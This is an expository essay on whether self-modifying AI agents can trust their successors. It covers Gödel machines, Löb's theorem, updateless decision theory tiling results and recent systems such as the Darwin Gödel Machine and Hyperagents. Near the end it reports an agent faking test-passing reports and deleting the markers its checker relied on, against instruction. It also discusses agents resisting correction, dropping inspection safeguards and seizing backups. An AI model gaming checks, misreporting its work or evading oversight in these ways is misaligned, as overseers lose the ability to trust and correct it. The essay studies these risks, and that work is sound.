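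If the machine switches now, it has 980 steps left and solves 196 puzzles. If it waits, it solves one puzzle with the old subroutine during the next ten steps, spends 20 steps switching, and solves at most 194 more in the remaining 970, for a total of at most 195. Waiting longer makes the result worse. Switching now is therefore the better choice, and the machine can prove the target theorem.

To do so, the machine has to prove that the new subroutine gives correct answers, an ordinary fact about a short program. It doesn't have to assume that the proofs it would find by searching longer are sound. Even if they were nonsense and the machine approved rewrites at random, it could not score more than 195 by waiting.

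Deleting the proof searcher matters here because a new program that kept it might later have replaced the fast subroutine with something worse, so 196 points would no longer be guaranteed. Schmidhuber expects some machines to delete their searchers, but only in what he calls uninteresting environments, where a program that does one simple thing forever earns the highest reward.

### Replacing the proof searcher

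Now suppose the machine will run for a long time in a difficult world and cannot identify the best program. Its searcher proposes a replacement for itself that uses the same axioms and tests the same techniques in the same order, but twice as fast. The old searcher would find its next rewrite, R, after 200,000 steps, and the new one would find it after 100,000.

If R earns an extra point every thousand steps, having it 100,000 steps sooner is worth 100 points. If R *loses* a point every thousand steps, having it sooner costs 100 points. The machine doesn't know what R is, so it must argue in general terms:

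1. The new searcher will switch to R only after it has proved the target theorem for R.
2. So the axioms prove that R is better than continuing to search.
3. Therefore R is better than continuing to search.
4. So, other things being equal, it is good to reach R sooner.

Line 3 is the trust step again. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "if the target theorem for R is provable, then it is true" only if they already prove the target theorem for R. The new searcher was supposed to find that proof.

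Schmidhuber gives a similar rewrite as an easy case. He suggests that the machine might readily prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the negligible time the change takes, without calculating the exact utility of either option. He is right that the machine only has to prove which utility is higher. But a faster search is an advantage only if its results are good, as Yudkowsky illustrated with the machine that gives electric shocks twice as fast. The obstacle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff formalized in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* therefore arises in one of the simplest improvements a Gödel machine could make to its own searcher.

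The machine can avoid line 3 if it uses the extra speed differently. Suppose the new searcher does each part of the search in half the time, holds back the result until the old searcher would have reached it, and spends the spare steps on puzzles. Every later switch then happens at the same moment and installs the same program. Whether those switches are good or bad, they are the same in both futures, and the new program has the points from the extra puzzles as well. The machine can prove this by comparing the two programs, provided that solving more puzzles affects nothing except the score. (It must also check that the old searcher would not have switched during the few steps lost in the handover, which takes only a short calculation.)

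So a Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher if its later decisions stay exactly the same. Like cousin_it's step-counting rule, the target theorem compares the new program with the old one and doesn't require the old one to be any good. The comparison stops helping when the new searcher would decide sooner or differently, which is usually the reason for wanting a better searcher.

### Fallenstein and Soares's objections

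Fallenstein and Soares translate the Gödel machine into their model, which has a safe default action and untrusted suggestions. The default in that model can be to do nothing, whereas a Gödel machine's default is to remain a Gödel machine, including all the rewrites that may follow.

One of their two objections is the Löbian obstacle, which arises when a Gödel machine evaluates a switch to another Gödel machine with the same theory.

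Their other objection concerns the right-hand side of the target theorem. The machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, they would prove everything, so its searcher might happen to find a "proof" in favour of the best program there is. Because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that a merely good rewrite is better than continuing to search, and so it would reject the rewrite.

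Fallenstein and Soares go too far in concluding that the machine cannot prove that *any* action is strictly better than its default. In the puzzle example, even the luckiest machine scores only 195 by waiting, because waiting takes time and the hardware limits what any program can do. The searcher that holds back its results is another exception, because it benefits from the same lucky accidents. Their objection does apply to rewrites that change later decisions and leave room for improvement, which would include most of the interesting ones.

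Schmidhuber offers a relaxed target theorem that replaces ">" with "≥", so the machine may make any change that does no harm. This doesn't answer the objection, because a lucky accident could still make waiting strictly better than the proposed rewrite.

The default matters, because Fallenstein and Soares have a partial solution for their own model. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the first reward by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on. After ten steps, all future rewards total at most 1/1,024. If a plan were worse than the default, it would eventually fall so far behind that no future reward could make up the difference, and a finite calculation would show this. The agent can therefore use the weaker series of theories described earlier, in which each theory guarantees the next only for claims of this kind. In a world that a program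 could compute, the agent can then justify rewrites indefinitely.

Such an agent only has to show that each new version does at least as well as a simple default, whereas a Gödel machine has to show that its successor does better than the current machine would have done, including any later improvements the current machine would have made. Fallenstein and Soares tried to extend their result to the Gödel machine and could not.

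### Schmidhuber's replies on destructive changes and the limits of proof

People often ask Schmidhuber what stops later changes from being destructive, since the target theorem seems to cover only the first. He answers that the utility of the first change already includes the effects of every later change that depends on it, so a single proof covers every level of self-improvement. He gives the same answer in his Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, where he calls it the main point of the design.

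He is right about what a true target theorem guarantees, but the theorem's wide scope does not answer the critics. They doubt that the proof exists, and a theorem that covers the whole future is harder to prove than one that covers the next step.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine can't make some useful rewrites. Any consistent theory of this kind leaves some true statements unproved, so even with unlimited computing power the machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. Someone could construct a strange environment in which it never proves a target theorem. In the lecture he adds that no Gödel machine can overcome the limits Gödel identified in 1931.

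Schmidhuber doesn't think this should worry anyone. He writes that if no proof shows that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". But a human engineer could install the faster proof searcher. She believes that the axioms are true, so she expects the rewrites it finds to be improvements. The machine can't prove this from the same axioms. She could add her belief to the machine as another axiom, but this would only add one layer to the descending chain of theories.

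A better defence starts from Schmidhuber's remark that a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. Such a machine only needs to trust proofs short enough for its successors to find within that life. In principle, it could use its axioms to settle whether those proofs are reliable by checking every one, but this would take far longer than its lifetime. Much shorter arguments exist, but the logician Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that a theory's proof that no contradiction can be derived within a given length must itself get longer as that length increases. Nobody has worked out the details that determine whether a long-lived machine would have the resources to find such a proof and would gain enough from it.

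Later systems with similar names do not rely on proof. Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, presents self-editing coding agents as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine.

### Which requirements the design meets

The Gödel machine can rewrite all of its software. Once a designer has chosen the axioms and an initial problem solver, a programmer could write down the whole machine, so it passes the same test as the program for perfect chess. It evaluates any new goal by the old one, which protects the old goal as far as the axioms are true. Its rule is also consistent with the Vingean principle, because it lets the machine approve a successor without predicting the successor's exact actions.

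The design meets the naturalistic principle only in part. The axioms describe the machine's hardware as physical, and Schmidhuber imagines a machine that will run for 100 years and proves it should spend ten of them building itself a faster computer. But the initial problem solver doesn't have to prove anything before it acts. If it is an ordinary learning algorithm, it could direct a robot arm to build a second machine with quite different software, and the strict rule would not apply because the switchbit never changes.

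The dispute is about tiling. The optimality theorem covers only the switches a machine makes, so a Gödel machine that never proved a target theorem and never changed its code would satisfy it. Answering the critics would require a proof, from reasonable axioms, of the target theorem for a successor that improves on its predecessor by finding new proofs and acting on them, and Schmidhuber's paper does not contain one.

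## Choosing rewrites by expected utility

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after it has proved that the new program has a higher expected utility. A less strict agent could drop the proof and install whichever successor it estimates has the highest expected utility, as it would choose any other action. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out. But the agent still needs a reason to trust its successors, and the reason that worked for proof-based agents depends on a feature of proofs that probabilities lack.

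### Why a successor may rightly overrule its parent

If PA proves X, then PA with any extra axioms also proves X. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. A successor that starts with its parent's axioms and then learns more never has to withdraw a theorem. A probability, however, can fall when new information arrives.

Suppose an agent has to deliver medicine tomorrow. Taking the bridge earns 100 points if it is open and nothing if it is closed, while a longer road always earns 70. The agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the river will flood overnight. If it floods, the bridge has a 50 per cent chance of being open; otherwise it will certainly be open. The probability that the bridge is open is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Taking the bridge has an expected value of 90 points, so the agent prefers it to the road.

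That evening the agent hands over to a successor, and the river floods overnight. The successor therefore values the bridge at 50 points and takes the road, though both agents were right given what they knew.

The parent should even prefer a successor that checks the river and avoids the bridge after a flood. Its expected score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94 points, compared with 90 for a successor that always takes the bridge.

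Suppose the successor's flood sensor is broken and reports a flood half the time, whatever the river does. The successor doesn't know this. It takes the bridge on half of all days and the road on the other half, averaging 80 points, so the parent should refuse to hand over. Yet this successor also does what it believes to be best. Knowing that a proof-based successor would act only on proofs from true axioms was enough reason to trust it, but knowing that a successor will act only on its best estimate is not. The parent needs grounds for expecting the successor's later beliefs to be better than its own. Logical induction provides those grounds only in the limit.

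A fixed standard also doesn't carry over from proof-based agents, which can require a proof of G at every handover. If the delivery agent could act only when the expected score was at least 85, the parent could take the bridge, but after a flood its successor would have no permitted action. Lowering the threshold to 60 would give the successor a permitted action after a flood, but it would also let the successor take the road on a dry day, when the bridge is certain to score 100.

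### Between the best rewrite and a good-enough one

The agent could instead search for the best available rewrite, but no computer can complete such a search even for chess moves. For programs in general, a faster computer would not solve the problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a *gate*, a program that must always reach a verdict on whether a proposed successor is an improvement. Suppose the present agent fails at some task, and a proposed successor contains a copy of the gate and runs the copy on the successor's own code. The successor is written to fail at the task if the gate accepts it and succeed if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong.

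Letting the gate choose randomly doesn't help, even if it may err a third of the time. Asking it only to pick some improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help either, because the list can contain the same kind of contrary successor. The result rules out only gates that are right about every possible program. A gate can still be safe if it rejects whatever it can't verify, but Moser and colleagues show that such a gate, including the Gödel machine's, misses infinitely many real improvements.

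So an agent with limited computing power has to settle for less than the best rewrite. Suppose it accepts any successor that is at least 99 per cent as good as itself. After 100 such rewrites, it may be only 37 per cent as good as the original, and after 500, less than 1 per cent. If it instead required every successor to meet a fixed minimum, the decline would stop there, but the agent could drop to that minimum in a single rewrite, and no later version would have a reason to recover the loss.

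Demanding a measured improvement every time doesn't prevent decline if the measurement is limited. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each scores higher than the last on a test with a time limit, while doing worse overall. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Correct in time (test score) | Correct but too late | Wrong | Correct in all (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
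| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each version produces one answer faster and stops trying to produce another. A gate that checks only the test score accepts all five changes, even though together they halve the true score. This can happen without anyone trying to fool the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but nobody knows how fast such losses could grow if the program proposing the changes adapts to when these tests are run.

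A test of the next version may also miss what that version will do to its own successors. A proposition in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes two cases with the same language model, starting agent, tests and first successor. In both, the starting agent solves one task in four and its successor solves two in four. The next version solves three in four in one case, but no later change helps in the other. If later updates are unrestricted, no test of the first step can tell the cases apart.

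*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines agents that accept a change if they can prove that it immediately raises their utility, and points out that this rule may undermine their ability to learn. For example, an agent might repeatedly allow itself more complicated explanations, fitting its past data better each time. Eventually it could fit any data at all, and it would have no guarantee of predicting new cases well.

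### Which agents would change their own goals

If an agent without these limits could maximize expected utility perfectly, would it keep its goal? Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that it would, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent also pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates its future.

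Their example is a chess-playing agent that receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose that ten games remain, that the agent expects to win half of them, and that after the change it would play carelessly and lose them all. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the two options as follows:

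| Agent | How it values the future | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | by whichever utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| ignorant | by its present utility function, assuming that it will go on playing as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| realistic | by its present utility function, taking into account how the changed program will play | 5 | 0 |

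The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may ruin itself by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits. The realistic agent does not change its goal.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every version it turns itself into also chooses optimally by the *original* utility function, in every situation that actually arises. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would make a mistake after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the mistake lowers the successor's expected utility. A perfect maximizer would therefore install a successor without the mistake. The same reasoning applies to each later version.

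In 2012, Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal agent does not modify itself. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal realistic agents, including those that choose arbitrarily between equally good options. It also doesn't require a penalty for self-modification, so the agent can still install a faster program that makes the same choices.

The theorem concerns a very idealised agent. It always finds the best option, and it knows exactly how every possible change would affect every later choice, which is the kind of prediction the Vingean principle rules out. It can change its utility function or its way of choosing, but not its beliefs. Its observations can't depend on the changes it has made to itself. The theorem also doesn't exclude tampering outside the agent. A realistic chess-playing agent might leave its utility function alone but alter the chess program so that it reports wins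 that never happened.

Keeping the goal is desirable only if the goal is right. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent with a badly specified goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the agent to learn its goal gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because it usually expects an experiment to achieve less than the best action it already knows.

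*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls such results conditional and cites work by Jakub Tětek and colleagues on agents with bounded rationality. In 2020, they found that self-modification can make an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially if the agent doesn't always choose the best action. Slight errors in the agent's goal or model of the world did not compound in this way.

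This can happen when an agent discounts the future. Suppose an agent can earn one point a day, and counts each day's point as worth 90 per cent of the previous day's. Its whole future is then worth 10 points today. It accepts any plan that comes within 0.1 points of the best. A rewrite that makes it useless from day 45 onwards loses only 0.097 points as valued today, so the agent may accept it. But the rewrite removes the agent's chance to reconsider on day 45, when its remaining future would again have been worth 10 points and it would have given up at most 0.1 of them.

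### Updateless decision theory

In the delivery example, the parent and its successor disagree about the bridge, but they can agree on a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. The parent values "Take the bridge unless the river floods" at 94 points, more than any other policy. Under this policy, the successor takes the road because it has learned of a flood. If both agents follow the policy that looked best at the start, the successor can act on what it has learned without contradicting its parent.

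*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is built on this idea. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance, even if another action looks better now. It evaluates that commitment using its *prior*, the probabilities it held before making any observations.

A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows the difference from ordinary decision-making. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45. After the coin lands heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that updates on the result refuses.

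People disagree about whether it is rational to pay, but the puzzle matters for self-modification either way. Before the toss, an updating agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays, so its way of deciding doesn't tile. A UDT agent would already pay, so it gains nothing from the rewrite.

In the original version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately:

response to observation o = the action a with the highest E(utility, given that my policy assigns a to o)

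Here E is the expected value under the prior. Dai noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other press is red, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing the whole policy in a single calculation.

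### The 2025 tiling theorem

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport published tiling results for UDT in *Understanding Trust* (March 2025). In their model, a policy is a table of observations and responses, and a self-modifying action overwrites entries in the table. An earlier version of the agent *trusts* a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later version.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 is easy to prove. Any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it. In a fair world, where outcomes depend only on what the agent does, the two policies have the same value. But UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions at once, so the agent never has to trust a later decision it hasn't predicted. Demski and his co-authors therefore find the result unsatisfying.

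Their main theorem covers UDT 1.0, which never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if five assumptions hold. (*Argmax* is the mathematical term for whichever choice gives the highest value.)

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action forces exactly one response to one other observation, and that response isn't itself a self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as giving it freely, if the agent's outward behaviour is the same. |
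| Faith in Joint Argmax | Suppose the agent's response to another observation comes from maximizing over both choices together. It expects to do at least as well as with the best pair it could name. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the best response to the other observation, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know which action the rule will produce. |

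The proof also assumes a *coherent prior*, one that obeys the laws of probability. The agent has to know exact expected values that in practice it could learn only through a lot of calculation, although the paper doesn't list logical omniscience as an assumption.

For a small case, let the delivery agent choose a vehicle in the evening and a route in the morning, with these scores:

| | Bridge | Road |
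|---|---|---|
| Van | 80 | 50 |
| Truck | 60 | 40 |

In the evening it can also load the van and wire itself to take the bridge. The proof compares this with leaving the route open:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, loading the van and wiring in the bridge is worth the same as loading the van and freely taking the bridge, which is 80.
2. This can't be more than the best pair of vehicle and route, which is also worth 80.
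3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least 80 if it loads the best vehicle and later takes whichever route comes from maximizing over pairs.
4. By Action Coordination, the UDT rule will pick that same route in the morning, when it considers routes alone.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will follow this rule. So the value in step 3 is simply the value of loading the best vehicle and leaving the route open.

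Wiring in the bridge therefore gains nothing. The same steps work for any self-modifying action that the theorem allows, however large the table.

If the agent were only 90 per cent sure it would take the bridge in the morning, and otherwise expected to take the road, it would value the van with an open route at 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77. Wiring in the bridge would then look 3 points better. Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this case. Action Coordination excludes the case of the red and green buttons, where the best pair is green and green but the rule picks red for the second press. An agent that knew this would prefer to press green now and wire itself to press green again.

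Under Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent must know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and his co-authors compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also admit that the proof needs a probability distribution that can describe its own expected values. The reflection principle of Christiano and his colleagues could supply one, but no program can compute that distribution.

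### What "no strict preference" leaves open

An agent might make a rewrite that it is indifferent to. Suppose the designer wants the delivery agent to show inspectors its log on request, but the utility function counts only deliveries. Rewriting itself to refuse would leave the agent's expected score unchanged, so it might do so. Over many rewrites, it could lose any safeguard that its utility function doesn't value.

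The agent may also be wrong to be content. Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to expect *at least* the value of the best pair, so an agent that overrates its later choices also satisfies the assumption. It might expect 95 points from the morning's decision, leave the route open, and then take the road for 50. The theorem uses only the agent's own prior and utility function, so an agent with a terrible goal can meet all five assumptions.

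In this model, the value of a policy doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to calculate it, so the usual reason for a rewrite, to think faster or better, is missing. The theorem gives an agent a reason to leave itself as it is, but the predecessor in the register game wanted a reason to hand over to a more capable successor.

The permitted changes are also far smaller than a full self-rewrite. Each one fixes a single response and is certain to work, and none replaces the prior, the utility function or the decision rule. Demski and his co-authors expect future theorems can relax this limit considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because some of the consequences always lie in the future.

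### Agents that have not finished thinking

A more realistic theorem would cover agents that are still working out the consequences of their beliefs. Logical induction describes such agents, but it fits badly with UDT. A UDT agent defers to its prior, which here would be the early beliefs of a logical inductor. Those beliefs can be almost anything, because the inductor has done little computation by then.

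Demski and his co-authors want the agent to defer to its early beliefs only when there is a good reason to. Their example is a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and you see some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11, the point at which the expected loss of $10 after heads equals the expected gain of $100 after tails. If Omega instead averages over everything you might have seen, you should ignore the practice tosses and pay. The agent should treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but it is unclear what counts as an observation when it learns something by calculating.

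The agent's entire state of belief could count as the observation. But a sentence that lists all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that also assigns probabilities to such sentences. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that this inductor, with some further conditions on how the agent's beliefs fit together, would allow a better tiling theorem, but they don't prove one.

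*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed manuscript that cites work from September 2025, attempts the next step by allowing the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount. It shows that this error passes through the proof without growing. In the van example, an agent that undervalues the open route by 3 points sees at most a 3-point advantage in wiring itself.

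The manuscript then considers an agent that faces the same kind of decision repeatedly. The agent tests hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended option with a predicted payoff. Under the manuscript's conditions, both the agent's average error and the average advantage it sees in modifying itself shrink towards zero.

An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making serious errors. If it made a large mistake on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would make only seven in the first million days. But a mistaken rewrite on any of those days might be irreversible.

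The conditions are also demanding. One version of the theorem requires that the agent's choice in one situation carry no information about its choice in another. To show why, the manuscript gives an example in which the van would score 0.9 over the bridge and 0.2 by road, and the truck 0.8 and 0.1, so the van is better on either route. But if the agent believes it will take the road after loading the van and the bridge after loading the truck, it values the van at 0.2 and the truck at 0.8, and loads the truck.

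Another version replaces this condition with a requirement to explore. The agent must try every pair of choices infinitely often, though more and more rarely, and the average payoff of each pair must stay the same over time. It doesn't have to actually modify itself, because under fairness it can try the forced response freely and see what happens. In the register game, however, it would have to keep writing losing pairs such as 3 and 5, losing 1,000 points each time. An agent that decides only once can't use this method.

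The manuscript also adopts the further conditions on belief that Demski and his co-authors only conjectured would help. Its self-modifications still fix one response at a time, and the agent uses the same logical inductor before and after the change. If the successor had its own inductor, there would be two sets of prices, and a central step of the proof would need a way to compare them. The manuscript leaves open how to do this. A full self-rewrite would raise the problem immediately, because the agent could replace its inductor.

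## Whether self-modifying systems in practice need the missing account

Engineers have already built programs that rewrite much of their own code, and none of these programs depends on a tiling theorem. Their builders test each new version and keep the ones that work. Anyone who thinks the missing account matters in practice has to explain why this will stop being good enough. The case goes roughly like this:

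1. Advanced AI systems will make many deep changes to themselves, or build many generations of successors.
2. Some of these changes could ruin the system's goals or its reasoning.
3. Testing cannot rule this out.
4. The remaining option is to reason in general terms about what a successor will do. An agent that reasons this way about a successor like itself has to trust its own kind of reasoning, and nobody knows how it could justify that trust.

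Critics have objected to each of these claims. Recent self-modifying systems provide some evidence about the first three.

### How much present systems rewrite

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent made of a language model, which is a neural network trained to produce text and code, and a Python program that gives the model instructions, runs the commands it generates and determines how its answers are used. The agent can rewrite the Python program but not the model, which was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout the rewriting.

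A run starts with a single agent that has two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
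4. The child attempts ten tasks, and if it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set.

The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores no higher than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. The agents can't change the archive, the rule for picking parents or the tasks.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes let the agents, for example, replace a few lines of a file without overwriting the rest, and write several solutions and have a model choose between them. They also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0 per cent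 of the SWE-bench tasks with the original program and 59.5 per cent with the rewritten one.

The Polyglot results also show how selection can inflate a score. The best agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used during the run but 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, although the starting agent had scored about 14 per cent on both. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents as well as good ones. The SWE-bench figure also comes from tasks used during the run, so it may be somewhat too high as well.

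In this system, people had written the step that proposes new features, and no agent could change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Hyperagents*. A *hyperagent* is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent starts with a single instruction, to modify any part of the code. The language model, the tasks, the scoring program and the number of rounds stay fixed, and so does the rule for picking parents, except in one side experiment. As before, a new version joins the archive if it runs.

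The results on tasks held back for the final test, or in the case of coding on the full benchmark, were as follows:

| Task | Starting agent | Best agents (median of five runs) | Hand-built comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| coding (Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 | – |
| predicting which papers a conference accepted | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| writing reward functions to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

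The starting score of zero on conference papers is misleading. The first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the system had become better at improving itself. They took meta agents from the runs on papers and robots, stopped them from changing, and gave each 50 rounds to build a grader for solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent typically produced a grader that scored 0.0, while the evolved meta agents, starting from the same task agent, reached 0.620. The evolved agents had acquired general methods, such as recording scores across versions and noting which changes had failed.

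This is good evidence that a program can improve the part of itself that makes improvements, but there is less evidence that the gains build on one another. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with a head start reached 0.640 and those without one reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. In the side experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for picking parents. They did slightly better than with random picking and slightly worse than with the researchers' rule, but neither difference was statistically significant.

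Companies that train language models also use them to help build the next ones. In an early example from May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to divide up some of the calculations used to train Gemini. By the company's figures, this made the calculations 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. An automatic test measured the speed of each proposal, and people still decided what to train and whether to release it.

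Present systems change themselves often, but only in shallow ways compared with a full self-rewrite. No hyperagent can alter the network that does its thinking or the program that scores it. This may not last, since Zhang and colleagues hope that later agents will rewrite their own training scripts and train new models. Training a new model is a much deeper change than editing a tool, because it can replace every number in the network. An AI that took over the whole job of building its successor might make only a few such changes, but each would affect nearly everything about how the successor thinks.

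### A perfect score without the task done

The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced a small example of a harmful rewrite. Sakana AI reports that the agent sometimes wrote a command to run its tests, followed by a report that they had all passed, without running anything. The fake report then entered the model's context, so the agent later treated its code as tested.

The researchers tried to get the system to modify itself so that it stopped faking tool calls. They had the Python program put markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and received up to 2 points for avoiding fake calls and using its tools properly.

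After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting tool output from the text when no tool had run. Another had reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two changes but still had the original fault. It had removed the code that put the markers in the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone. With no markers to copy, fake tool calls passed the check. The change looked like routine tidying because it replaced the markers with a neater format for recording tool use.

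Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't. The agents also could not rewrite the checking code, and it ran as written. It failed because it relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. A fixed verifier therefore protects a system only if the system cannot control the information the verifier relies on, or if the verifier can confirm that information.

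Nobody has reported a similar case with hyperagents. Zhang and colleagues discuss it as a risk, and point out that keeping the final test tasks secret doesn't stop agents from exploiting weaknesses in the training score. They also report an ordinary mistake that the system later corrected. One version of the paper reviewer was too harsh, and after several rounds of adjustment a later version accepted 94 per cent of papers and was right only 52 per cent of the time. The meta agent identified the overcorrection in its notes and rewrote the instructions with stricter criteria.

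A sceptic can reply that removing a marker is much less serious than corrupting an AI's goals. The language model did not change, so any values it had were intact. A more capable AI might also protect its goals by recognizing the part of itself that encodes them and leaving that part alone while improving the rest, much as the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues do in theory.

This is plausible for a program whose goal is in a labelled file. In a neural network, nobody knows how to locate the part that encodes the goal, and the AI might not know either. Its judgement about which parts are safe to change also comes from the reasoning it is about to modify. The marker case shows that a rewrite can raise the measured score and disable a safeguard in the same step without anybody designing it to, though it doesn't prove that deep changes will go wrong.

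### What tests and backups can catch

Both research teams relied on being able to undo mistakes. When a child can no longer edit code, the system discards it and picks another parent from the archive. In one *Hyperagents* experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that every new version replaced the one before. Without the archive, the typical run still scored 0.0 at predicting paper acceptances, compared with 0.710 with it.

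The archive also weakens the argument that small risks accumulate over many rewrites, because a bad rewrite does no lasting damage if somebody notices it and restores the previous version. The builders of such a system can accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure per rewrite as a nuisance.

Backups help only if the fault is noticed and the system that restores the old version still works. An agent that can no longer edit code will fail its first few tasks, so the fault is easy to notice. A successor whose goal has changed may do every task well, because doing so also serves the new goal, and may then behave differently once it has more power than it had during testing. By then, it may control the machine that holds the backups or have started other copies elsewhere.

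Better tests would catch some of these faults. Researchers can keep changing the tasks, examine the network itself and try each version in many simulated emergencies. None of these methods can exclude a fault that appears only in situations nobody has simulated, so testing can't rule out disaster. The same is true of bridges and aircraft, which engineers still build. This limit counts against self-modifying AI in particular only if its undetected faults are unusually likely or unusually hard to reverse.

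Suppose a detailed copy of a human brain, running on a computer, tries to become far more intelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values. It checks each change as carefully as a person can. People disagree about what would happen. Defenders of the logical research expect that the copy would either end up broken or with different values, or stop long before the billionth change because it realizes that ordinary reasoning can't give it enough confidence. They think that only formal proof could make most of the changes safe enough.

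Critics reply that people already predict their own and other people's behaviour fairly well without formal proofs and without running into Löb's theorem, so some other kind of reasoning might be reliable enough for self-modification. Defenders accept that such reasoning may exist but doubt that AI researchers will find it by accident.

Nobody can run this experiment, and the billion changes may make the problem sound harder than it is. Many improvements are like replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one, which the copy could check completely. The risk would come mainly from changes to how it thinks and what it values, and nobody knows how many of those it would need.

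### Choosing successors that are easy to check

If tests are not enough, an AI could still use proof without solving the problem of self-trust. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, but people who work on program verification point out that the AI chooses its own successor, so it can design one that is easy to reason about.

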